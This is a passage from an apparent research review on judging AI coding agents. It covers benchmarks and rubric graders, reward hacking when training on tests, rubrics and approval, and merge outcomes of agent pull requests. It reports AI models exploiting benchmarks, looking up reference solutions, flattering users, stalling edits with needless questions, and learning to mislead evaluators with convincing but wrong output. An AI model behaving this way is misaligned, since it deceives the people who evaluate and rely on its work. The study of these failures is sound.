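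Lu and colleagues describe the 81 per cent benefit in one place as the reduction in wrong passes compared with SWE-Bench Pro, and in another as the reduction in all misclassifications, including wrong failures, compared with "other leading benchmarks". If an older benchmark had 10 wrong passes and 10 wrong failures per hundred patches, removing 81 per cent of the wrong passes would leave 11.9 errors, while removing 81 per cent of all errors would leave 3.8.

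Lu and colleagues also state that a maintainer would approve any change that meets the criteria. Maintainers could test this by reviewing passing patches, mixed with some human-written changes, without seeing the rubric's result. Lu and colleagues report no such review, so FrontierCode has no measured agreement with merge decisions and no human baseline.

Outsiders can't easily fill that gap, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro only because it could read them. Independent checks would be especially useful because Cognition has a commercial interest in the subject, though that doesn't show that the scores are biased. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page lists Devin among the agent programs that run the models being scored. Silas Alberti, one of the benchmark's authors, has tested nearly every Claude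 model inside Devin, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026).

### What the scores depend on

At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on each of FrontierCode's three sets of tasks. It scored 13.4 per cent on Diamond (the 50 hardest tasks), 34.3 per cent on Main (the 100 hardest) and 51.8 per cent on Extended (all 150). Because each set contains the smaller ones, readers can estimate a model's score on each third of the tasks. The table also shows Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model at the time.

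| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest 50 | 13% | 4% |
| Middle 50 | 55% | 28% |
| Easiest 50 | 87% | 79% |

(The calculation assumes that each model used the same reasoning setting throughout. Cognition reports the setting that scored best on each set.)

Opus scored more than three times as high as Kimi on the hardest third but only about 10% higher on the easiest third. Someone who reads only the Diamond result might conclude that models can hardly ever write mergeable code, although Opus did well on a third of the benchmark. Lu and colleagues don't explain how they decided which tasks were hardest. If they used models' results, that selection partly explains Diamond's low scores.

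In October Cognition released a new version of FrontierCode with larger tasks and more blocking criteria. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports scores of 45.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 42.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 28.6 per cent for Grok 4.7. These scores do not measure progress since June, because the tasks and the criteria have both changed.

The new version puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the task doesn't state but that an agent should be able to infer. For example, a thorough agent fixes a reported bug and also the same bug in a parallel part of the code. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, however, OpenAI treated tests for behaviour that the task hadn't asked for as faults in the benchmark. The two positions are compatible if a careful contributor could find the requirement in the code. An agent that searches the code can find a second copy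 of a bug, but nobody could have inferred the exact wording of scikit-learn's warning. Many cases will fall in between, and their scores will depend on what the rubric's author considers obvious.

FrontierCode's standard may also be higher than the one maintainers apply. In 80 per cent of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged. Some may differ because the task combines several pull requests, but Cognition also found that merged changes often mishandled unusual cases. In one merged change, an AI agent discovered a security vulnerability. A rubric that catches such faults is useful, but maintainers might still have merged a patch that fails it.

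### Jobs without a patch to test

Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* uses rubrics for work that SWE-bench leaves out. In 124 of its tasks, the agent has to answer questions about how a program behaves. One question is what happens when maddy, a mail server, tries to deliver a message to another server that never replies. The agent has to run the software and report the sequence of connection attempts, how long each one lasts and which log entries mark the retries and the final failure. The answer is a written explanation, so a program can't simply compare it with a stored one. The best models get a perfect rubric score, the strictest threshold, on about 30 per cent of these tasks.

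In another 90 tasks, the agent must write missing tests for existing code. The tests should cover the behaviour described, stay within that scope and follow the project's conventions. The best models score below 45 per cent. The benchmark's third part covers refactoring, or restructuring code without changing what it does.

Unlike Cognition, Scale Labs publishes its data, so others can inspect it. But the tasks come from public projects, and Scale Labs found that models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had started looking up the projects' own solutions. It changed the test-writing data in July to prevent this. Keeping tasks private doesn't fully solve the problem, since the projects behind them are still on the internet. Version 1.1 of FrontierCode scores any run zero if it is flagged for consulting a source that contains the solution.

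### Turning a project's rules into programs

Maintainers have already written down many of their requirements in guides for contributors. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) turned these guides into SWE-CC, a benchmark that covers the same 12 projects and 500 issues as SWE-bench Verified. A language model extracted 1,759 rules from the guides. The researchers kept the 823 that were mandatory and a program could check, and had the model write a checker for each. For example, the sympy project limits the first line of a commit message (the note that accompanies a saved change) to 71 characters, so the checker counts the characters in that line for every commit the agent made.

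The scoring itself uses no language model, and checking a finished run takes at most about a fifth of a second on a laptop. However, the rules have to be specific to each project. For example, Django requires an issue number in commit messages, while Flask forbids one. Only 12 of the 823 rules closely resemble a rule in another project.

Dang and colleagues tested four models, each with two agent programs. When the agents had to find the rules themselves, they broke an average of 43.1 per cent of those that applied to their work. They tried to open the guides in only 28.9 per cent of runs. Giving agents the rules in a single file raised compliance by nearly 9 points and barely changed the pass rate on the tests.

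The models ranked differently on compliance than on pass rate. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest pass rate under both agent programs but the second-highest compliance. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest compliance under both programs, although its pass rate was the second-highest under one of them.

A broken rule isn't necessarily a reason to reject a change. Django's guide tells contributors to test true-or-false results with assertIs, which accepts only the exact value True. In one passing patch, the agent used assertTrue, which also accepts values that count as true, such as the number 1. The tested code could return only True or False, so the choice made no practical difference. SWE-CC gives this lapse the same weight as failing to disclose AI use, which a maintainer might take much more seriously. Agents followed the rules on AI-assisted contributions only 15 to 21 per cent of the time.

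SWE-CC also covers conduct that a reviewer can't see in the submitted patch. In runs that fixed the issue, half of the violations occurred in the agent's working steps, such as committing code without first running the tests.

The checkers make mistakes too. Two software engineers reviewed 150 of them and accepted 87.2 per cent. An average run triggers 22.6 rules, so the engineers would probably have rejected the checkers for about three of them. Dang and colleagues also class 64 per cent of the checkers as approximations of the written rule. The benchmark is therefore better at showing which kinds of rule agents neglect than at counting violations exactly.

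### Rubrics that a model writes

Few companies could spend 40 hours of a maintainer's time on each task. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, have a model write the criteria instead. Their method needs no tests and never runs the patch:

1. An agent explores the project's code as it was before the change and reads the issue.
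2. It writes a list of yes-or-no criteria that any correct solution should meet, and gives each a weight of 1, 2 or 3.
3. A model judge reads the issue, the patch and the criteria, without seeing the weights or the rest of the code, and marks each criterion as met or not.
4. The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

The target number of criteria depends on *L*, the number of lines that the human fix changed:

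number of criteria = 8 + *L*/12, rounded, up to a maximum of 60

A 17-line fix, the average in METR's March study, would get 9 criteria, and a 500-line change would get 50.

A rubric typically costs 25 cents to write, and scoring a patch costs half a cent. At those prices, scoring five models on 500 tasks would cost less than $140.

To test the method, Gerek and colleagues scored 7,291 patches for SWE-bench Verified from 15 systems. When one patch for a task passed the tests and another failed, the rubric scored the passing patch higher about 83 per cent of the time. When they ranked the systems by their scores on failed patches alone, the order was almost the same as the order by pass rate, with a rank correlation of 0.968 (1 would mean identical orders). Better systems seem to come closer to a solution even when they fail, which fits the higher partial credit that stronger agents received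 in *Act As a Real Researcher*.

This is good evidence that the rubrics can stand in for tests when a company wants to compare models on its own code, but much weaker evidence that they can stand in for a maintainer. The researchers used test results both to choose the instructions for writing rubrics and to judge whether the rubrics worked, so agreement with the tests can't show that the rubrics detect what tests miss. The instructions also give the lowest weight to things like added tests and changelog entries. Among patches that passed the tests, those that resembled the human fix scored higher, which suggests that some criteria favour one solution over equally valid ones.

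Gerek and colleagues don't treat the size of a score as meaningful outside its own rubric. A score of 80 per cent means the patch meets an estimated 80 per cent of the weighted requirements. The missing 20 per cent could be a small omission or an error that stops the program from running, and the judge may overlook such an error because it reads the code without running it.

### A model judge for freelance work

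The Center for AI Safety tried having a model make the whole judgement in the Remote Labor Index. The judge was an agent that opened the AI's work and the professional's in real applications, inspected both and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers calibrated it on work by four earlier models, adjusting a single threshold until it accepted about 3.3 per cent of the work, the share human judges had accepted overall. They then used it to judge work by two newer models.

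| Model | Accepted by human judges | Accepted by the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) |

The judge overstated GPT-5.5's success by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8's by a factor of 2.3. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar results.

Calibration of this kind matches only the total, so wrong acceptances can offset wrong rejections, and the judge's error rates may differ for other models. The judge accepted at most about 3.4 per cent of the earlier models' projects that humans rejected, even if every project it accepted was one of these. It accepted at least 28 of the 225 GPT-5.5 projects that humans rejected (12.4 per cent) and at least 25 of the 220 from Opus 4.8 (11.4 per cent). The judge was therefore more than three times as likely to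 accept a failed project from the newer models, and a threshold set on the older ones couldn't allow for that.

The most likely reason is that the newer models' failures were harder to recognise. Incomplete or unusable files were common among early deliverables, and a judge needs little skill to reject them. To spot the fault in GPT-5.5's bathroom redesign, however, the judge had to open and inspect the 3D model. The Center for AI Safety points out that this takes skill with professional software, which is where current agents are weakest. A model judge therefore tends to miss faults because it lacks the same skills as the agent that made them.

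Raw agreement can hide this problem, as it can with human judges. With 28 wrong acceptances and no wrong rejections, the model judge would still have agreed with the humans on 88 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects.

That is a reason for caution about GDPval's automated grader, which predicts which of two pieces of work an expert would prefer. The Center for AI Safety reports that OpenAI found the grader agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other, and that OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for them. If the extra disagreements were random, they would do little harm to an average over many tasks, but if they mostly favoured one model, or the AI's work over the human's, they could shift a model's win rate by several points.

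### One rubric or many small questions

FrontierCode and the generated rubrics both divide a judgement into separate criteria. For written answers, a simpler method may work better. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of using a language model to give a written answer a numerical score. The study used student essays, two sets of biology tasks and a benchmark of harmful requests, all of which experts had already scored.

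The best method was to give the model the whole rubric in one prompt and ask for one score. Compared with baseline model graders, it reduced the average distance from the experts' scores by 9 to 25 percentage points. Splitting the rubric into smaller criteria, having a model refine the rubric first, and using software to search for better instructions all did consistently worse than simpler methods. The instructions found by software often fitted quirks of the artificial examples used for tuning. A list of separate items sometimes helped with smaller models or tasks with many criteria, but had no consistent advantage.

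This is compatible with FrontierCode's approach. The experts in RAND's data had scored each answer on a scale, and a model that answers many small questions has to combine its answers the way the experts implicitly did. FrontierCode's maintainers specify how to combine the criteria themselves, and programs check many of them. None of RAND's four sets involved reviewing code changes, so the study can't show whether a single prompt would predict a maintainer's decision better than a detailed rubric.

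In several cases, the single-rubric grader was at least as accurate as non-experts, at less than a thousandth of the cost. The human comparison was a small pilot, and matching non-experts is a modest achievement where they judge badly, as the crowd workers did in translation. Dev and colleagues recommend replacing or supplementing non-expert graders with models, but advise benchmark builders to check their graders against experts in the field.

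### Ranking models and measuring their level

Like a test, a substitute judge can get the overall level of scores wrong and still rank models correctly if its error rates are similar for all of them. The Index's model judge produced a ranking that matched the human one fairly well, with a correlation of 0.90, and correctly placed GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 well above the earlier models. The disagreement must have been among those earlier models. Their human-judged results ranged only from six to ten projects, so even a second human panel might have ordered them differently.

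But in that comparison, the models that completed more projects also produced more convincing failures, so the judge's errors exaggerated a real difference. Two models of the same generation might not follow this pattern. Suppose one completes 8 per cent of projects and the judge wrongly accepts 3 per cent of its failures, while the other completes 6 per cent and the judge wrongly accepts 12 per cent of its failures. Even if the judge accepts all the good work, it will score the weaker model at 17.3 per cent and the stronger one at 10.8 per cent. Model judges are therefore most trustworthy for large differences between models that fail in similar ways. Benchmarks that run code are less prone to this error, because a patch that crashes is rejected even if it looks good.

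Written criteria or a model judge can replace reviewers for measuring absolute performance only when the fixed check measures exactly what the user wants to know, such as whether a commit message is short enough. An estimate of how much work a client or maintainer would accept needs human verdicts on output from the models being evaluated, because error rates measured on older models may no longer apply.

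A model judge could still reduce the number of human verdicts needed. For GPT-5.5, people could have reviewed only the 43 projects that the model judge accepted instead of all 240. At the Index's average of 11.4 minutes per review, with three people per project, that would take about 25 hours instead of 137. They would also have to sample the 197 rejected projects in case the model judge had missed good work, which could use up most of the time saved. If they reviewed 50 and found nothing acceptable, the other 147 could still include about ten acceptable projects, which is a lot when the human judges accepted only 15 in total.

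## What happens when models are trained on each kind of score

Developers also use tests, rubrics and human verdicts to train models, and training on a score can make it less accurate. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

### How a score trains a model

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores for its own attempts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the basic loop:

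1. The model receives a task and writes responses.
2. A scorer rates each response. Researchers call the rating a reward.
3. The training program adjusts the model so that highly rated responses become more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

The loop then repeats on many more tasks. The reward is only a number, so training reinforces a response that scored well by mistake as much as one that deserved its score.

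For code, the scorer is usually a set of tests. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has an agent remove a feature from a working project, then trains its model to restore it, using the project's tests as the reward. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward for passing all the tests the standard recipe. Giving credit for each test passed can work badly. On a task with one test for the fix and 51 for existing behaviour (the medians in SWE-bench), a patch that did nothing would earn 98 per cent of the credit. CodeLift therefore gives more weight to tests that few attempts pass.

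Training on approval needs far more ratings than people can supply, so developers commonly ask people to choose between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and use its predictions as the reward. If a product has enough users, developers can also train its model on what those users do. Cursor's autocomplete model handles over 400 million requests a day, and *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes training it on whether users accept or reject its suggestions.

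### Why the best score is partly error

Suppose a judge scores drafts out of 10. A draft worth 6 that the judge overrates by 3 will beat a draft worth 8 that the judge underrates by 1. With more drafts, the winner is more likely to be one the judge overrated.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, where quality and error both follow a bell curve and are unrelated. If both average zero, then

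expected quality = score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality and error have equal variances, half of any score is error on average. The table shows what happens when someone picks the highest-scoring output and both have a standard deviation of 1.

| Outputs to choose from | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | Quality if the score had no errors |
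|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Quality still improves in this example, but only half as much as the score does. For quality to fall, the errors must behave differently among the highest scores. Gao and colleagues suggest answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

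In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) found a fall of this kind in code. Kadam had models write up to 16 programs per task, then picked one using a score that relied heavily on an analyser, a program that flags likely faults without running the code. With more programs to choose from, the chosen programs had fewer flagged faults, but for two of the four models they passed fewer hidden tests.

Pass-or-fail tests have the same weakness. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's programs are correct, 5 per cent are wrong but pass the tests, and the rest fail. If training eliminates the failures and keeps the other two groups in the same proportion, every program passes. But wrong programs that pass now make up 20 per cent of the output instead of 5 per cent, even though the model has learned no new mistakes.

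Persistent scoring errors matter more in training than random ones. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Noise tends to cancel out over many attempts, but a bias towards long answers rewards length every time.

### Weak tests as rewards

A gap in a set of tests is a persistent error, because the same wrong program passes every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of such gaps by training copies of a small model on the same 250 short Python problems. Some copies were rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the others for passing a separate set of about 105.

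The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the weak tests but failed the larger set, and confirmed that about 48 per cent were wrong. Yet on new problems, the copies trained on the larger set scored only 0.2 points higher than those trained on the weak tests, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.4 to 0.7. Wrong passes were about as common at the start of training as at the end, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. This fits the example above, in which training selects existing errors without teaching the model to look for gaps in the tests.

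Stronger tests helped much more in *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which trained coding agents on 4,889 tasks whose tests were known to be too loose. After 200 training steps with repaired tests, the agent scored 59.1. With the original tests, it never scored above 55.5 in 350 steps. Every task had faulty tests, while many of Zhang's had adequate ones, which probably explains part of the difference. Zhang also used much shorter tasks and doesn't claim that the result holds for larger models or longer training.

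More capable agents sometimes find ways to satisfy the tests without doing the task. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from the AI company Poolside, describes a training run whose score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20 per cent over a weekend, to about 64 per cent. Scores on other benchmarks did not jump, and Poolside traced the increase to an exploit.

### Code quality after training on tests

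METR suggested in August 2025 that training on automatically checked rewards might make models better at what programs can check than at other things. This could contribute to the difference it had found between code passing tests and code being fit to merge.

The difference could grow even if training on tests harmed nothing else. In the earlier example, a model passes the tests 70 per cent of the time and independently meets each of four other requirements 80 per cent of the time. If training raises the pass rate to 95 per cent and changes nothing else, the acceptance rate rises from 29 to 39 per cent. The model becomes more useful, but the gap between the two rates widens from 41 to 56 percentage points.

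Pass rates can rise quickly. Together AI reports that 200 steps of training on tests raised one agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 23 to 42 per cent. The effect on other aspects of code quality is much less clear, because few researchers have checked. Kadam reviewed 124 studies that trained models to improve some aspect of the code they write, and only 15 measured any other aspect.

*RLPF* (2026) found that 36.6 per cent of a model's correct programs were no faster than the baseline after training on tests alone, compared with 15.0 per cent when the reward also counted speed. The comparison used a single training run for each reward, but the result is what one would expect if test scores depend little on speed.

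Comparisons between models are more encouraging about maintainability. Kadam compared 13 current models and found that those that solved more new programming-contest problems also wrote code with fewer flagged maintainability faults (a correlation of −0.96) and got higher marks from a model judge. Their code was not noticeably faster. These results count against the idea that improving test results makes code less clean, but they can't isolate the effect of training on tests, because developers may also have trained the same models on code quality.

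### Training on approval

Gao and colleagues' 2022 study is still the standard demonstration of what happens when training optimises too heavily for predicted approval. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the large one, then optimised a language model against each of them. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

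When they picked the best of *n* answers, the true score followed the curve

true score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a *d* of about 2.4, and the best of 60,000 only about 3.2. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve with the same rise and fall. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. A common safeguard, penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point, did no better than stopping the training early.

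*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for methods that train on people's choices without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a formula for how the outcome depends on the amount of preference data, and it fitted their experiments closely. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large model in place of people, so neither study covers people's own mistakes.

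In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, without knowing whether it came from the trained model. Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved more of their work, including more of the wrong answers.

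| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model trained on verdicts about similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | The two easiest tests for each problem | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

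After training, the question-answering models made up more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less often. The evaluators didn't put in less effort. When checking programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it.

The programming reward was a fixed test used in place of evaluators' approval. Wen and colleagues noticed that evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, which made their faults harder to see. This is some of the most direct evidence that training on a narrow test can make code less readable. But two easy tests are an unusually poor reward, and the ten evaluators were students. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models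 gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

In April 2025, OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. An update to the GPT-4o model caused it to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25 and started withdrawing it on April 28. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

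OpenAI's usual measurements had not revealed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive user data. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let such concerns block a release. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment separating the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes, so how much the ratings contributed to the problem is unknown.

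Developers still train on users' reactions. Cursor uses this method and can release a new version of its Composer coding model about every five hours. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's account, the model also learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, since users can't reject an edit they haven't received.

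### Training on rubrics

A rubric can reward qualities that tests don't check and can be more explicit than a single approval rating. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a test-based reward as a rubric with one item. Longer rubrics usually need a model judge, so training can exploit the judge's mistakes or the rubric's omissions.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge to apply the rubrics. Every 25 steps, they had three leading models check the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to mark as met. On medical questions, the three models unanimously rejected 39 per cent of the weak judge's new credits early in training and 65 per cent by the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The weak judge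 had often given credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

Even with the better judge, comparisons made with and without the rubric disagreed. When the three leading models compared medical answers, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

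About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a warning, and only about 9 per cent rewarded avoiding faults or being correct. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this explanation is based on correlations.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar trade-off in medical consultations. Training raised coverage of the expected content by five points but lowered appropriateness by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. The paper attributes the drop to rewards that add up points, which let extra content offset an inappropriate answer. A blocking criterion could prevent this, but only for faults its author had listed.

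The judges in these comparisons were also models. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their judges agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but they did not check whether people shared the judges' overall preferences. Voters in public arenas tend to favour longer answers, so ordinary users might have rated the trained model more favourably than these judges did.

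Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the training judge's scores alongside those of a stronger judge from another model family. If one rises while the other falls, a constant bias in either judge can't be the cause. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) reports that combining rubric scores with a reward for overall preference worked better than either alone on chat, science and medical tasks, though simply adding the two did less well.

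### Mixed rewards for code

Rewarding code quality alone can fail badly. Kadam describes an earlier study, REAL, in which a model learned to produce empty code or comments, because a file with no code has no faults to flag. Developers therefore usually keep tests in the reward and add something else alongside them.

Cognition trained its SWE-1.5 coding model (October 2025) using tests, rubrics for code quality, and an agent that tried out the finished product in a browser. Teo, Jha and colleagues argue in *Introducing SWE-1.5* that rewarding only correctness produces needlessly long code with too much error handling. Before training began, experts also looked for ways to fool the graders. Teo and colleagues don't report how much the code improved, and they expected larger effects in later models because SWE-1.5 had relatively little of this training.

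Other reports of success measure only part of what a maintainer wants. *SWE-RM* (2025) added a model's assessment of each patch to the test reward and gained 3 points on SWE-bench Verified, but that benchmark scores patches by tests. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) found that rubrics could identify unnecessary edits and missed edge cases in patches that passed the tests, which suggests rubrics could supply a useful reward.

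In Kadam's experiment, training removed many faults that an analyser flagged but made no difference that human raters clearly noticed. The experiment rewarded two open models for passing tests and for having few flagged faults. Flagged maintainability faults fell by about 14 and 15 per thousand lines compared with the untrained models' first attempts. However, two human raters scored the code only 0.07 points higher out of 5 than the best of four attempts by the untrained models, with a margin of error of about 0.26. This comparison is demanding because the best attempt was chosen using a score based partly on the analyser.

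A reward aimed at a specific weakness, such as the missing tests that METR found, can do better. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) rewarded agents for the quality of their tests as well as their fixes. On 270 held-out issues from SWE-bench Verified, the median number of checks per test rose from 0 to 5 for an ordinary model and from 0 to 11 for one that had first learned from examples. The tests also became shorter, and the share of fixes that were correct on the first attempt rose by 4.0 and 7.8 points respectively.

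### A lasting limit or missing training?

METR left open whether the faults it saw were fundamental or whether better training and instructions could remove them. It noted that agents were already making partial progress on documentation, testing and formatting, and that much depended on whether model judges could provide a good reward for this kind of work.

Later evidence suggests that most of those faults reflected a lack of training. Agents got better at writing tests when the reward covered it, and a program can check formatting directly. In METR's later study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had improved mainly in code quality, but Anthropic has not published enough about how it trained the model to say why.

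Training is less likely to eliminate the gap. A maintainer may reject a change for a reason the reward doesn't cover, and the rubric experiments show that qualities outside the reward can get worse while the score improves. Better judges and regularly updated human feedback can reduce this problem, but each new reward will also leave something out. METR also said human standards for readable code might matter less once AI systems do most of the maintenance, though it thought this somewhat unlikely.

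Nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures how much of the gap training can close. Researchers would need to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one rewarded only for passing tests and the other also rewarded for quality. Maintainers would then review patches from both without knowing which copy wrote them, and their verdicts would have to be kept out of the training. Detecting a rise in acceptance from 40 to 50 per cent would take roughly 385 patches from each copy, which in total is more than twice as many as METR's four maintainers reviewed.

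## What happens to AI code submitted to real projects

Software projects have accepted or rejected hundreds of thousands of changes written by AI agents. These decisions determined what went into the software, whereas METR's maintainers only said what they would do with a patch. But the projects weren't trying to measure the agents, and their decisions can depend on who submitted a change, who repaired it and how strict the project is, as well as on the code.

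### Nearly a million pull requests

Most of the evidence comes from AIDev (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub up to August 1, 2025. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), a pull request counts as an agent's work if it has the agent's account name, a label added by the agent's platform, or signs of a non-human author in its commits. Code that a developer copied from a chatbot has none of these markers, so AIDev misses it.

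Most studies use a smaller set of 33,596 requests from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks). AIDev also includes the comments, reviews and code for these requests. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that, by the time of data collection, the projects had merged 71.5 per cent of these requests and closed 21.6 per cent without merging, while 6.9 per cent were still open.

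The average hides large differences between agents. The overall rates in the table follow from counts that Kraishan (2026) gives in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, and the rates for bug fixes come from Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*

| Agent | Pull requests | Merge rate | Merge rate for bug fixes | Account that opens the request |
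|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 82% | The developer's |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 42% | The agent's |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 43% | The agent's |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 68% | The developer's |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 57% | The developer's |

Without Codex, the overall merge rate would be 51 per cent. Codex's lead is just as large for bug fixes alone, so easier kinds of task don't explain it. The last column, based on *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), suggests that Codex leads because the developers who run it open the requests themselves and often have permission to merge them. Among requests that reached a decision, the median time was under an hour for Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for Copilot. Across all five agents, only 39.7 per cent of requests drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's.

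Each agent's merge rate varies with the kind of task. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* found that projects merged 84 per cent of documentation changes but 55 per cent of changes meant to improve performance. For Copilot, the rates were 61 and 27 per cent.

### Revisions before the merge

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, compared 567 Claude Code pull requests with 567 that the same developers had made without it in the same projects. The projects merged 83.8 per cent of the Claude Code requests and 91.0 per cent of the others. (AIDev's rate for Claude Code is lower partly because it counts open requests, which Watanabe and colleagues left out.)

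Of the merged requests, 54.9 per cent of Claude Code's and 58.5 per cent of the others needed no revision. Multiplying these figures by each group's merge rate shows that about 46 per cent of all Claude Code's requests were merged as first submitted, compared with 53 per cent of the others. Revisions to Claude Code's work most often fixed bugs (47.7 per cent) or updated documentation (29.0 per cent).

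Reviewers made or requested only some of these revisions. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 364 merged pull requests from AIDev. In 7.7 per cent, the agent had revised its code after a reviewer's comments, and in another 7.7 per cent, a reviewer had added changes directly. Reviewers had prompted or made changes in 29 of Copilot's 49 merged requests but only one of Codex's 167. They mostly intervened over missing tests, the setup of automatic checks and project conventions. METR's staff had found much the same faults in August 2025.

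### Why projects closed the rest

Alam and colleagues studied 8,106 pull requests meant to fix bugs. Projects merged 65.0 per cent of them and closed 26.1 per cent without merging. The researchers spent about 100 hours reading the code, comments and linked issues for a random sample of 326 closed requests to find the main reason each was closed.

| Cause | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Another pull request had solved the problem | 72 | 22.1% |
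| Tests failed | 59 | 18.1% |
| The fix was wrong or incomplete | 50 | 15.3% |
| Nobody had worked on it for some time | 30 | 9.2% |
| The issue was unimportant or out of date | 26 | 8.0% |
| The review was never finished | 18 | 5.5% |
| Maintainers rejected it after review and revision | 16 | 4.9% |
| Nobody reviewed it | 15 | 4.6% |
| The project gave no explanation | 13 | 4.0% |
| Deployment failed | 10 | 3.1% |
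| Other reasons | 10 | 3.1% |
| The software would not build | 7 | 2.1% |

Technical failures (failed tests, wrong fixes, and build or deployment problems) account for 39 per cent of the closures. Another 30 per cent happened because the project no longer needed the change. No test of the patch could have predicted these closures, and they are not evidence of how well the agent writes code. Bad style and needless length, which METR's maintainers often objected to, have no separate category.

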